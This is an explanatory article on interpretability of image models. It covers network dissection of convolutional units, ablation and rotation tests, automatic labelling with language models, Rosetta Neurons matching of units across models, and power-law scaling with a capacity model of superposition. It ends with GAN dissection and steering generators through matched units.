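The training images affect which objects a network detects. Zhou and colleagues found that both networks trained on ImageNet had more detectors for dogs than for any other object. In the networks trained on Places, the most commonly detected object was water for AlexNet and airplanes for ResNet. For the same architecture, training on Places also produced detectors for more kinds of object than training on ImageNet. Bau and colleagues suggest that this is because a scene contains many objects, so detecting them helps to classify it.

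*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* also tracked individual units as an ImageNet-trained AlexNet continued training on Places. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 139 kept their label. Among the other 117, two dog detectors became horse and cow detectors, and a detector of white dogs became a waterfall detector. The old and new concepts had similar shapes in 47 cases, similar textures in 31 and similar colours in 18. A unit's object label can therefore change while the visual pattern it responds to stays much the same.

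Self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory that developed network dissection, published lists of the units that matched a labelled concept with IoU ≥ 0.04. An AlexNet trained on Places205 had 99 such units out of 256, covering 61 concepts. A network trained to predict sound from video frames had 48 out of 256, covering 21 concepts. Only 11 of those 48 have labels for objects, parts or scenes, including two each for cars, trees and heads. A network trained to predict the camera's own motion had 37 out of 256, covering 13 concepts, and only four of the 37 detect objects or scenes. The Places205 network had trained for 2.4 million steps, eight times the usual number, so this comparison exaggerates the effect of training with labels.

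The task also affects simpler detectors. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, because its input contained no colour. Object detectors do not require training on a fixed list of classes, since many appeared in a ResNet-18 trained from scratch to help write captions. These self-supervised methods all date from 2017 or earlier and most used AlexNet, so newer methods such as DINOv2 may not have the same shortage of object detectors.

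### Changes with depth

The human descriptions of the Places205 AlexNet show how the mix of detectors changes from layer to layer.

| Layer | Units described | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
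| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Colours account for 63% of the described units in the first layer and 6% in the fifth, while objects rise from 4% to 59%. Some early "object" units probably respond to something simpler, because a second-layer unit receives input from a patch only 51 pixels wide. That is enough to recognise the texture of grass but rarely a whole object.

The researchers saw a similar shift towards objects and scenes in VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. Two layers before the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a later version of the method found detectors for 28 object classes and 25 kinds of part. In the last convolutional layer, it found detectors for 51 object classes and 22 kinds of part. The count for parts therefore peaks slightly earlier than the count for objects, although it differs little between the two layers.

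### Rotating the unit axes

Individual units might be easy to label only because most directions in a layer correspond to something recognisable. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random combinations of high-level units were as interpretable as single units. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the last convolutional layer of the Places205 AlexNet.

The full rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and on ImageNet, and the number fell in both. The Places365 network lost more, but it also had more detectors to begin with.

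The rotation did not make the layer less useful. When the researchers froze the network up to this layer and retrained the layers above it, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotated activations and 51.9% with the original ones. Single units are therefore special in a way that classification accuracy alone does not measure.

Some labels still appear after a layer's axes are rotated. MIT CSAIL's *49/384 units covering 17 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* reports results for a fully rotated fourth layer of AlexNet. Its object detectors score no more than 0.06, but several rotated axes match grid textures, with scores up to 0.17. A texture label is therefore weaker evidence than an object label that a unit's own axis is meaningful.

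The test covers one network at a time, so it does not show that two networks share the same axes. Training methods can also affect how well units line up with concepts. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet while slightly improving accuracy. Bau and colleagues suspect that it makes the axes easier to rotate during training. The drop in detectors can't be a general rule, because ResNet-152 also uses batch normalisation and has the highest number of unique detectors.

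### Removing object detectors

A unit that is active on airplanes might have no effect on the network's answer. Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) by removing units from a VGG-16 trained on Places365. They set the units' activations to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still distinguish one type of scene from all the others, on a balanced test where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

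For "ski resort", the four units whose individual removal did the most damage detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on new ones. Other scenes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by an average of 3.6%. Units important for many classes matched labelled concepts more closely than units important for one class or none.

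The network therefore uses these units. This does not prove that the labels are correct, because removing a unit removes everything it responds to, including anything its label leaves out. The researchers also altered a photograph of a ski resort, in ways a person could not see, so that the network classified it as a bedroom. Activations fell in the detectors for snow and trees and rose in the detectors for beds and sofas, in parts of the image that contained no beds or sofas. These units thus respond to patterns that usually indicate an object but can occur without it.

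The ablation tests cover only one classifier. The same paper also applied dissection to an image generator, but these experiments don't show that corresponding units in two classifiers have the same effect on the same classes.

### Why two dog detectors may differ

A shared label shows only that two units' masks overlap with the same concept. In the earlier example, a unit's mask covered 200 of the 1,200 dog pixels. A unit in another network could cover 200 other dog pixels and get the same score of 0.13 for "dog". For example, the first unit might mark only heads and the second only legs.

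Units that detect the same object can differ in what else they respond to. In a GoogLeNet trained on Places365, one of the two best airplane detectors scored 0.144, close to the 0.150 of the best one in VGG-16. But the GoogLeNet unit responds to white ellipsoids as well as to jets. Another GoogLeNet unit responds to both horses and dogs. Two networks with 20 dog detectors each could therefore be detecting different breeds, body parts or kinds of fur. Matching units properly requires comparing their activations on the same images.

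In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several measures of selectivity on a large set of AlexNet units and found that the measures gave different estimates. These disagreements have led researchers to different conclusions about when networks learn object detectors and what the units do.

How well a unit seems to detect an object depends heavily on the measure, as the best-documented airplane detector shows. Unit 150 of the VGG-16 studied by Bau and colleagues has an IoU of only 0.09 for airplanes. But on ImageNet photographs, which the network was not trained on, a threshold on the unit's activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes, however. If the unit is equally accurate on airplanes and other objects, then in 100,000 images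 split evenly among the classes it would detect 171 of the 200 airplanes and give about 14,400 false alarms. Only about 1% of the images it flagged would show an airplane, so it would be a poor airplane detector on its own, even though its activation carries information about airplanes.

### What the labels miss

Network dissection can find only concepts that are labelled in its image set, Broden. Its developers give the corner of a room as an example of a feature with no label. A unit that detects the legs of wooden stools might also go unlabelled, since it would cover too little of the concept "chair" to pass the cut-off. The method also scores units one at a time, so it misses concepts that several units represent together.

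The labels also depend on the activation threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.5%, one AlexNet unit matches paintings and another matches horses, but at a looser threshold the best label for both is the colour brown. Neither label is simply wrong, but the usual method describes only a unit's strongest responses. Most of the unit's activity could come from something else, as with the curve detectors in InceptionV1.

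A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features but gets only one label, or none if it doesn't match any one concept well enough. Counting labelled units could therefore miss features that two networks share but combine differently.

The low cut-off can also exaggerate how much a network has learned. MIT CSAIL's *166/384 units covering 20 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* describes a network after only 1,108 training steps. Already, 43% of the units in its fourth layer pass. Many are labelled as grass detectors, with scores up to 0.14, but they probably respond to green or to fine texture. In the last convolutional layer of the fully trained Places205 network, only 39% of units pass, but they cover three times as many concepts. The number of unique detectors is therefore a better measure of learning than the number of labelled units, though a simple colour or texture match can still add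 a concept to the count.

### Automatic labelling with language models

*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes several later methods that address some of these limits. Clustered Compositional Explanations divides a unit's activations into five ranges and finds a separate description for each, so it also covers weaker responses. Linear Explanations describes a polysemantic unit as a weighted sum, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". MILAN trains a small network to write a description of the images that activate a unit most, while Describe-and-Dissect uses existing pretrained models for this. Neither of these last two methods needs a fixed list of concepts, but both still rely on the strongest activations.

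Researchers now often use vision-language models, which handle both images and text. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes a shift from inspecting images by hand to generating descriptions automatically, and then to using AI agents that propose and test hypotheses about a unit. The paper applies this approach to neurons in the monkey visual system, using computer models of the neurons to test the hypotheses.

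*LINE* (2026) uses a language model to find and revise descriptions without additional training, and works on convolutional networks, a vision transformer and DINOv3, a recent self-supervised model. For convolutional networks, it first reduces each activation map to one number per image. This discards where in the image a unit was active, which network dissection uses to distinguish a dog from the grass around it. In DINOv3, it labels the outputs of a normalisation layer instead of MLP neurons, so its "neurons" are not always equivalent to units in a convolutional network.

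*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) handles confusable concepts differently. It gives the vision-language model contrasting examples as well as images that activate the unit, and tests whether the labels improve. For example, if a unit is active on dogs on grass but not on empty lawns, the contrast rules out grass. The paper labels both ResNet channels and features that sparse autoencoders extract from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

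Free-form descriptions are more precise but harder to compare between networks. Two units that respond to the same images might get different descriptions, such as "dog snout" and "muzzle of a brown animal". A labelling model may also use the same familiar phrase for units that behave differently. Counting matching descriptions would therefore have the same problem as counting dog detectors, unless researchers also checked the activations.

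Labelling methods have improved, but the units of newer networks are not necessarily easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that neither larger models or datasets nor other design choices made individual units more interpretable, although larger models could in principle give each feature its own unit instead of mixing several together. This is compatible with the ranking of ResNet above AlexNet, because a layer with more units can cover more concepts even if its typical unit is no easier to understand. The study predates DINOv3, so it does not settle the question for the newest models.

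## Can individual units be matched between different models?

Two units labelled "dog" may respond to different parts of a dog, so a stricter test compares the units' activations on the same images. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to do this without labels and across architectures, and found units that respond to the same things in very different models. However, a larger study from 2026 found that bigger models have matches for a smaller share of their units.

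### The matching method

The method uses a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminative model, such as a classifier. The generator produces a set of images while a program records the activation maps of all its units. The program then runs the same images through the discriminative model and records its activation maps too. It uses the values after the activation function because these gave more distinct maps.

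Maps from different models often differ in size, so the program enlarges the smaller one by interpolation. For example, it stretches a 7-by-7 map to compare it with a 14-by-14 one. It then calculates the correlation between unit *j* of one model and unit *k* of the other:

$$r_{jk} = \frac{\sum_{i,x}(a_{i,x}-\bar a)(b_{i,x}-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,x}(a_{i,x}-\bar a)^2\;\sum_{i,x}(b_{i,x}-\bar b)^2}}$$

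Here *a* is the activation of unit *j* at position *x* of image *i*, *b* is the activation of unit *k* at the same place, and the bars denote averages over all images and positions. With 1,600 images and 14-by-14 maps, each sum has 313,600 terms. The formula ignores differences in scale, so two units correlate at 1 even if one is always ten times as active as the other. It does take position into account, so although a dog detector and a grass detector may be active in the same photographs, being active in different places lowers their correlation.

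The program compares units from all layers, since two models may detect the same thing at different depths. It keeps a pair only if each unit is among the other's *K* most strongly correlated units. This leaves many units unmatched, whereas one-to-one pairing would match as many as possible.

To compare more than two models, the program matches the same generator with each discriminative model in turn and keeps the generator units that have a partner in all of them. It never compares the partners with each other, so two partners that each correlate at 0.6 with the generator unit could have any correlation with each other from −0.28 to 1. Finally, the program matches the generator with itself and groups units with similar maps into one concept.

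### A three-by-three example

Suppose models A and B have three units each, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

With *K* = 1, A1 and B1 match because 0.90 is the highest value in both its row and its column. A2 also correlates most strongly with B1, at 0.70, but B1 correlates more strongly with A1, so A2 has no match. A3 and B3 match at only 0.25 because neither has a better partner. The method can therefore keep a pair that is more weakly correlated than one it drops.

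With *K* = 2, the method keeps five pairs. It recovers A2 and B1 but also adds A1 and B2, which correlate at only 0.30. Choosing five neighbours from thousands of units is much stricter than choosing two from three, but the rule still sets no minimum correlation. By contrast, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a study of five copies of a small language model, counts a neuron as universal only if its correlation exceeds a baseline by more than 0.5, a test that A3 and B3 would fail.

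### Shared concepts in eight models

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues applied the method to eight models. Three of them are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to generate images that a second network can't distinguish from photographs.

| Model | Design | Training task | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | Predicting class labels | ImageNet |
| DINO-ResNet50 | Convolutional | Self-supervised | ImageNet |
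| DINO-ViT | Vision transformer | Self-supervised | ImageNet |
| MAE | Vision transformer | Filling in hidden patches | ImageNet |
| CLIP-ResNet50 | Convolutional | Matching images with text | WebImageText |
| BigGAN | GAN | Generating images | ImageNet |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | Generating images | ImageNet |
| StyleGAN2 | GAN | Generating images | Cats or horses |

With 1,600 generated images and *K* = 5, they typically found about 50 concepts per dataset. They compiled separate dictionaries of concepts, some for a single ImageNet class. For the tench, a fish that often appears with the angler who caught it, some concepts were semantic, such as the fish and the person's head, hand and shirt. Others, such as contours, shading and skin tone, were not. Network dissection would miss contours and shading because its image set has no labels for them.

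Matched units can be at quite different depths. One set includes a unit from DINO-ViT's ninth layer and one from MAE's twelfth and last. Another includes units from DINO-ViT's first layer and MAE's second. This second set turned out to respond to the colour red when the researchers had the generator produce new images to activate it, though it had seemed to respond to hats.

Class labels can't explain all of these matches, because four of the five discriminative models were trained without labels. Shared training photographs might explain them, since four of the five discriminative models and two of the generators were trained on ImageNet. *Rosetta Neurons* shows its matches mainly as pictures, without a correlation for each pair or an untrained baseline. A dictionary for one class, such as tench, could also match two units that behave alike on pictures of that class and differently on everything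 else.

Correlation also doesn't show what a pair of units detects. The tongue was hidden in one picture of a briard, a breed of dog, but matched units in StyleGAN-XL and DINO-ResNet50 were still active where it would normally appear. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues give this as an example of a spurious correlation, perhaps caused by the surroundings in which tongues usually occur. The two units behaved alike, so the match may be valid even though "tongue" is the wrong description.

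### Growth with model size

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied how the number of matches changes as models get larger. They used a stricter rule, *K* = 1, and compared only the MLP neurons of transformers. The discriminative models came from three families of vision transformer: DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and Pixio, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. The generators were diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise, usually over many steps. The 2023 method had failed on diffusion models, so the new study used versions that need only one step.

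The vision models had about 80 million to 5 billion parameters and 40,000 to 600,000 units. The researchers paired models of similar size, generated 50,000 images spread evenly over the ImageNet classes, and counted the matches. The counts closely followed a power law:

$$R = cN^{\alpha}$$

*R* is the number of matches, *N* is the average number of units in the two models, and *c* is a constant that depends on the model families. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, ten times as many units give 10^0.6 ≈ 4 times as many matches, so the share of units matched falls to about 40% of its earlier value. Going from 40,000 to 600,000 units, the number of matches would grow about fivefold and the share would fall to about a third of its earlier value.

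The same range of exponents appeared when the researchers kept only units that matched across three model families. It also appeared in language models with up to 30 billion parameters, so it does not seem specific to images.

The fits had *R*² around 0.99, but each vision curve has only three or five points, and a straight line on a logarithmic plot can easily come close to three points. The models along a curve also differ in more than size. For the two largest sizes, the diffusion model came from a different family, which also changed the generated images.

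A controlled comparison of language models isolates the effect of size better. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues matched units between pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, at five sizes trained on the same amount of text. The smallest pair had 517 matches among 3,072 units per model, or 17%. The largest had 5,178 among 98,304, or 5%. The exponent relating the number of matches to the number of units settled at about 0.68 or 0.69 after roughly a sixth of the training. They report no equivalent experiment with vision models.

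### How many matches arise by chance?

The matching rule always finds at least one pair, because the highest correlation in the whole table is also the highest in its row and column, and chance can produce many more. If the correlations between two models with *N* units each were independent random numbers, any given pair would be a mutual match with probability 1/(2*N* − 1), so the expected number of matches among the *N*² pairs would be *N*²/(2*N* − 1). This is 1.8 for a three-by-three table, so the two matches in the example above would not be surprising. For large models it is about half of each model's units, far more than the matched share in Pythia.

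Correlations between real units are not independent, so the chance level has to come from an experiment. Dravid and colleagues randomly reordered one model's activations, so each one lined up with the wrong image or position in the other model. This left only about 20 to 100 matches, and the number did not grow systematically with size. It is probably so low because many units share the same nearest neighbour, and only one of them can be that neighbour's best partner.

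Untrained networks also had few matches and showed no consistent trend with size. In Pythia, pairs of untrained models had between 51 and 143 matches. Chance could therefore account for about a tenth of the matches found after training in the smallest models, but only about 2% in the largest. The controls show that most matches depend on what the networks learned, but not which individual matches are accidental.

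Loosening the matching rule by raising *K* produced more matches, but the power law still held, with exponents that stayed in a narrow range below 1. The set of matched units became stable only as the number of images approached 50,000, which suggests that some pairs found with 1,600 images might change with a larger sample.

Generated images could also distort the results, since the discriminative models learned from photographs. To check this, the researchers matched OpenCLIP with DINOv2 on both kinds of image. With at least 25,000 images, generated images gave about 93% as many matches as photographs, and the overlap (shared matches divided by all matches found in either set) was roughly 0.8. For every 100 matches found with photographs, generated images therefore gave about 86 of the same matches and 7 others.

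### Where in the network are the matches?

To compare models with different numbers of layers, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues divided each network's depth into 12 equal parts and counted the matched units in each part. Matches occurred at many depths. In one OpenCLIP model with about 300 million parameters, they were concentrated in the early layers, but their distribution by depth followed no consistent pattern across model sizes or between vision and language.

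The profile shows where mutual matches occur, but it counts a match at 0.3 as much as one at 0.9, so it does not show that early and late layers are equally similar across models. It also covers only transformers, and for vision it includes only matches between OpenCLIP and diffusion models.

### Are matched units easier to interpret?

As OpenCLIP models increased in size, the language model GPT-5.4 judged a larger share of their matched units coherent and a smaller share of their unmatched ones. For each model, the researchers chose five sets of 100 matched units and five sets of 100 unmatched ones. They showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each unit most, along with the activation maps, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. DINOv2 and the diffusion models showed the same trend with size.

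A separate test checked whether GPT-5.4's judgements had any basis. GPT-5.4 saw a unit's top 20 images, then had to pick out which of ten new images would activate the unit. Five of them did. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It can therefore often recognise what a unit responds to, though this doesn't show that its verdicts on coherence are correct. Dravid and colleagues point out that a unit for cats and dogs is coherent if the category is mammals but not if it is species. The test also covers only each unit's strongest activations.

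Excess kurtosis, a measure that doesn't require a judge, gave a similar result. It is high for units that respond rarely but strongly. In OpenCLIP, the excess kurtosis of the values before the activation function rose with model size for matched units and stayed flat or fell slightly for the others.

Zhou and Klindt (2026) provide independent support in *Complete or Sparse*, using VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers. They gave each unit an automatic interpretability score and measured its strongest correlation, positive or negative, with any unit in another network. More interpretable units had closer counterparts in all 12 comparisons (each of the four networks against each of the other three). Unlike a count of mutual matches, this method measures how close the best match is. But they used only one activation per image, so they did not test whether units respond at the same positions.

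Matched units also seem to matter more to a model's predictions, although the evidence comes from language models. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues switched off the 7% of units in a small Pythia model that had a match in GPT-2. This harmed the model's predictions much more than switching off the same number of unmatched units from the same layers.

### A capacity model of the power law

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues explain these findings with a model in which features compete for units. There are more features than units, so only some features can have a unit largely to themselves. The rest share units through superposition, and each network may combine them differently.

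The model ranks features by importance, meaning how much a clean signal for the feature would reduce the network's errors. The feature at rank *r* has importance

$$w_r = Cr^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta > 1$$

Each feature also has an isolation score *s*, calculated for the unit that represents it most cleanly. The score is the variance in that unit's activation that comes from the feature, divided by the variance from everything else. At *s* = 1 the feature accounts for half of the variance, and at *s* = 9 for 90%.

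The network then distributes isolation so as to maximise

$$\sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

The logarithm gives diminishing returns. Raising a score from 0 to 1 brings the same benefit as raising it from 1 to 3, or from 9 to 19. The budget grows in proportion to the number of units *N* because the total variance of the activations does, and κ is a constant.

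At the optimum, a little extra isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any, since otherwise the network could gain by moving some from one feature to another. The derivative of the benefit, *w*ᵣ/(1 + *s*ᵣ), is therefore the same for all these features. If *r*₀ is the rank at which isolation reaches zero, the derivative there is *Cr*₀^(−β). Setting the two equal gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \qquad \text{for } r \le r_0$$

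and zero for all less important features. Together, the scores must use up the whole budget. If rank is treated as continuous, integrating the scores from rank 1 to rank *r*₀ gives

$$\frac{r_0^{\beta}-\beta r_0}{\beta-1}+1 = \kappa N$$

In a large network, the term *r*₀^β is much larger than the others, so *r*₀ grows in proportion to *N*^(1/β). Suppose a feature produces a match if its score is at least τ. The last such feature has rank *r*₀/(1 + τ)^(1/β), which is a fixed fraction of *r*₀. The number of matches therefore grows as *N*^(1/β), so the exponent α is 1/β, which is below 1 because β is above 1.

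The formula is especially simple for β = 2, where the budget is (*r*₀ − 1)². With κ = 1 and τ = 3, it gives:

| Units | Rank at which isolation ends | Features that produce a match | Score of the 10th feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 101 | 50 | 101 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001 | 500 | 10,019 |

In the model, a hundred times as many units give ten times as many matches. The tenth feature, already well isolated, becomes about a hundred times better isolated, while a growing number of less important features must share the remaining units. This accounts for why only the matched units become clearer as networks grow.

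### From isolation to correlation

The matching method measures correlations, not isolation scores, so the model also needs a link between the two. Consider the units that best represent the same feature in two networks. After rescaling, each activation is the feature's signal, with variance 1, plus interference with variance 1/*s*. If the interference in one network is unrelated to that in the other, the units share only the signal, and their correlation is

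$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+1/s)(1+1/s')}}$$

where *s* and *s′* are the scores in the two networks. If both scores are 1, the correlation is 0.5. If both are 9, it is 0.9. A score of 9 in one network and 1 in the other gives 0.67, so a clean unit can't make up for a mixed partner.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, reach the same values in a different way. A unit that represents a single feature has a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with a unit in another network that mixes that feature equally with two others. The correlation is 0.5 if both units mix two features equally but share only one, such as cats and cars in one network and cats and boats in the other.

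To test whether networks mix features differently, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to represent 64 artificial features with 8, 16 or 32 units. The networks in each pair differed only in their random seed. They represented many of the same features, but combined them so differently that almost every unit's best match scored below 0.5. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) reports that other alignment scores can also be low, even for two networks with identical features. A unit without a match may therefore carry features that the other model also has.

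### Assumptions and exceptions

The capacity model depends on several assumptions:

- There are always more features than units, and the number of features grows at least in proportion to the number of units.
- The importance of features follows a power law, and both networks rank them in roughly the same order.
- Each unit's activation is a weighted sum of uncorrelated features.
- Training finds the best distribution of isolation.
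- Different networks mix the less important features independently of each other.

None of the vision experiments measures β directly. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 imply β values from 2 down to about 1.4, but these are inferred from the same counts the model is meant to explain. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues also ran simulations with β between 1.5 and 3, and the matching method recovered the predicted exponents. Because they built the simulated activations from the model's own isolation scores, the simulations confirm that the matching method agrees with the mathematics, but they do not test whether real networks follow the model.

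The assumption that each network mixes features independently is particularly uncertain. Longon and colleagues raise the possibility that networks converge on similar arrangements. Features that rarely occur together are good candidates to share a unit, so two networks trained on similar photographs could settle on the same combinations. If a unit in each network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, the two units would match closely even though neither isolates a single feature.

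The model and the experiments also define a match differently. In the model, a match must score above 1 in both networks, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.5. Any mutual pair counts in the experiments, so some of those matches may be too weak to count in the model.

Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived the power law from how networks train and that their measures of coherence are only proxies. They stress that matched units are only part of what models share, since some computations depend on circuits, attention or directions across many units. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), a study of 162 models, assumes that individual units have no canonical counterparts in other models and compares 50 dimensions per model instead.

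In the recent DINOv3 family, the successor to DINOv2, the number of matches did not follow the power law or even rise steadily with model size. DINOv3's training includes an extra constraint that keeps some internal statistics close to those from earlier in training. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how features are distributed across units, but they have not tested this by training the same model with and without it.

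## Do image generators and image recognisers share units?

A generator turns a code, such as a list of random numbers, into pixels, while a recogniser turns pixels into a label or an embedding. A classifier can ignore anything in a photograph that does not affect the label, but a generator has to produce the whole picture, including the wall behind a sofa. If both develop a unit for sofas, the most likely cause is the photographs they learned from, because neither the labels nor the direction of the computation can easily explain why both have one.

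The contrast is imperfect because a GAN's generator is trained to fool a second network, which is itself a recogniser. The generator could acquire some of its features from that network.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how researchers test a unit. A correlation shows that the unit is active where an object appears. Successful steering shows that a program can reach a desired picture by aiming for certain activations. To show that a unit has a causal role, researchers have to change only that unit. The evidence that generators and recognisers share units is mostly correlation and steering, because the causal tests cover each kind of network separately.

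### Units for trees, tables and sofas

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) examined Progressive GANs, each trained without object labels to generate one type of scene, such as churches or living rooms. They used a segmentation network to label the objects in the generated images, then scored each generator unit by its overlap with each object, as in network dissection. They chose a separate activation threshold for every pair of unit and object, so the scores are not directly comparable with those of classifiers.

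One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables of many colours, shapes and materials, with an overlap of 0.34, and a unit in a living-room generator matched sofas with an overlap of 0.29. Other units matched the same objects: 31 of the 512 units in layer 3 of the dining-room generator matched tables or their parts, and 65 of the 512 in layer 4 of the living-room generator matched sofas. People who looked at the living-room units agreed on a description for 201 of the 512. The automatic method produced high-confidence labels for 154 of these, and raters accepted 149.

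A generator's units are arranged differently from those in a classifier. In the living-room generator, which has 14 internal convolutional layers, almost no units in the first layer matched objects. Many did in layers 4 to 7, while from layer 10 on the units mostly matched materials, edges and colours. When Bau and colleagues dissected a kitchen generator in 2020, they found 41 units for parts and 19 for whole objects in the layer with the most matches. The last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 classifier instead had detectors for more kinds of object than of part.

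These results show that both kinds of network have units that correlate with the same named objects, but not that a generator's sofa unit and a classifier's sofa unit respond to the same features. A generator unit also isn't a detector in the usual sense, because it is active before the image exists.

### Switching units off and on

To test for a causal role, Bau and colleagues set a group of units to zero, or forced them to the values they typically have where the object appears. The average causal effect of a group of units *U* on an object *c* is

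$$\delta_{U\to c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]}{\mathbb{E}[s_c(x)]}$$

Here *s* is 1 where the segmentation network detects the object and 0 elsewhere, and the averages cover many images and positions. If trees cover 10% of the pixels normally, 25% with the units on and 5% with them off, the effect is (0.25 − 0.05)/0.10 = 2.

There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, too many to test, so the program gives each unit a degree of intervention between 0 and 1. It adjusts all the degrees to increase the effect, penalises large values, and selects the 20 units with the highest degrees.

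In a conference-room generator, switching off a group of 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which group it was. Switching off the units for tables and chairs made these objects smaller or sparser but rarely removed them. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove if nearly every training scene contains it.

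The 2020 study chose units by overlap alone. Switching off the 20 units in a church generator that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels, measured over 10,000 images. The rest of the scene stayed largely the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. The units therefore cause trees, but other units must also contribute, because nearly half the tree pixels remained. Similarly, a kitchen generator sometimes produced windows when its best-known window unit was inactive.

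Activating 20 door units on a building made the generator add doors that suited the building in size, style and orientation. Activating the same units on a tree or in the sky produced no door and had less effect on later layers, so a door unit's effect depends on the units around it.

In a further experiment, people picked out 20 units that were active on visible flaws in the images. Switching these off improved the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better). Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17, so the improvement depended on which units were removed, not just on how many.

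### Steering a generator through matched units

Dravid and colleagues connected the two kinds of network directly in *Rosetta Neurons*. Starting from the matched pairs of a GAN and a recogniser, they gave a new image to the recogniser only, and searched for a code *z* that would make the generator's units behave like their partners:

$$\min_z\; -L_{\text{act}}(z) + \alpha L_{\text{reg}}(z)$$

$$L_{\text{act}}(z) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(j,k)\in B}\;\sum_x \frac{(G^j_x-\bar G^j)(D^k_x-\bar D^k)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(G^j)\,\mathrm{var}(D^k)}}$$

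*B* is the set of matched pairs. *G* is the activation of generator unit *j* at position *x*, and *D* is the activation of its partner *k*. The means and variances come from the earlier matching. The regularisation term, weighted by α, discourages extreme codes, and no part of the objective compares pixels.

Suppose a pair of units responds to noses and the map has only four positions. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the recogniser's activations are (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 2.5), so the nose is at the last position. If the generator's nose is at the first position, its activations are (2.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5), and the products of the two units' activations at each position sum to −2. With no nose, the generator's activations are all −0.5 and the sum is −0.5. With the nose in the right place, the sum is 7. The search can therefore move a feature or make a missing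 one appear.

Using a StyleGAN2 trained only on pictures of cats, the method turned photographs of dogs into images of cats in the same pose. The matched units included some for noses, ears and contours. The method also turned sketches and cartoons into realistic images with a similar layout and pose. These examples show that the matched pairs carry information about parts and their positions in images other than those used to find them, but the evidence is a selection of pictures with no quantitative score.

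Dravid and colleagues scored StyleGAN-XL reconstructions of 5,000 ordinary photographs from the ImageNet validation set. The baseline minimised only a perceptual loss, which compares images by their features in a trained network. The other versions also rewarded agreement between matched units.

| Search guided by | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
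| Perceptual loss only | 13.99 | 0.340 | 0.48 |
| Plus matches with DINO-ResNet50 | 15.06 | 0.360 | 0.45 |
| Plus matches with CLIP-ResNet50 | 15.20 | 0.362 | 0.44 |
| Plus matches across all five recognisers | 15.42 | 0.365 | 0.46 |

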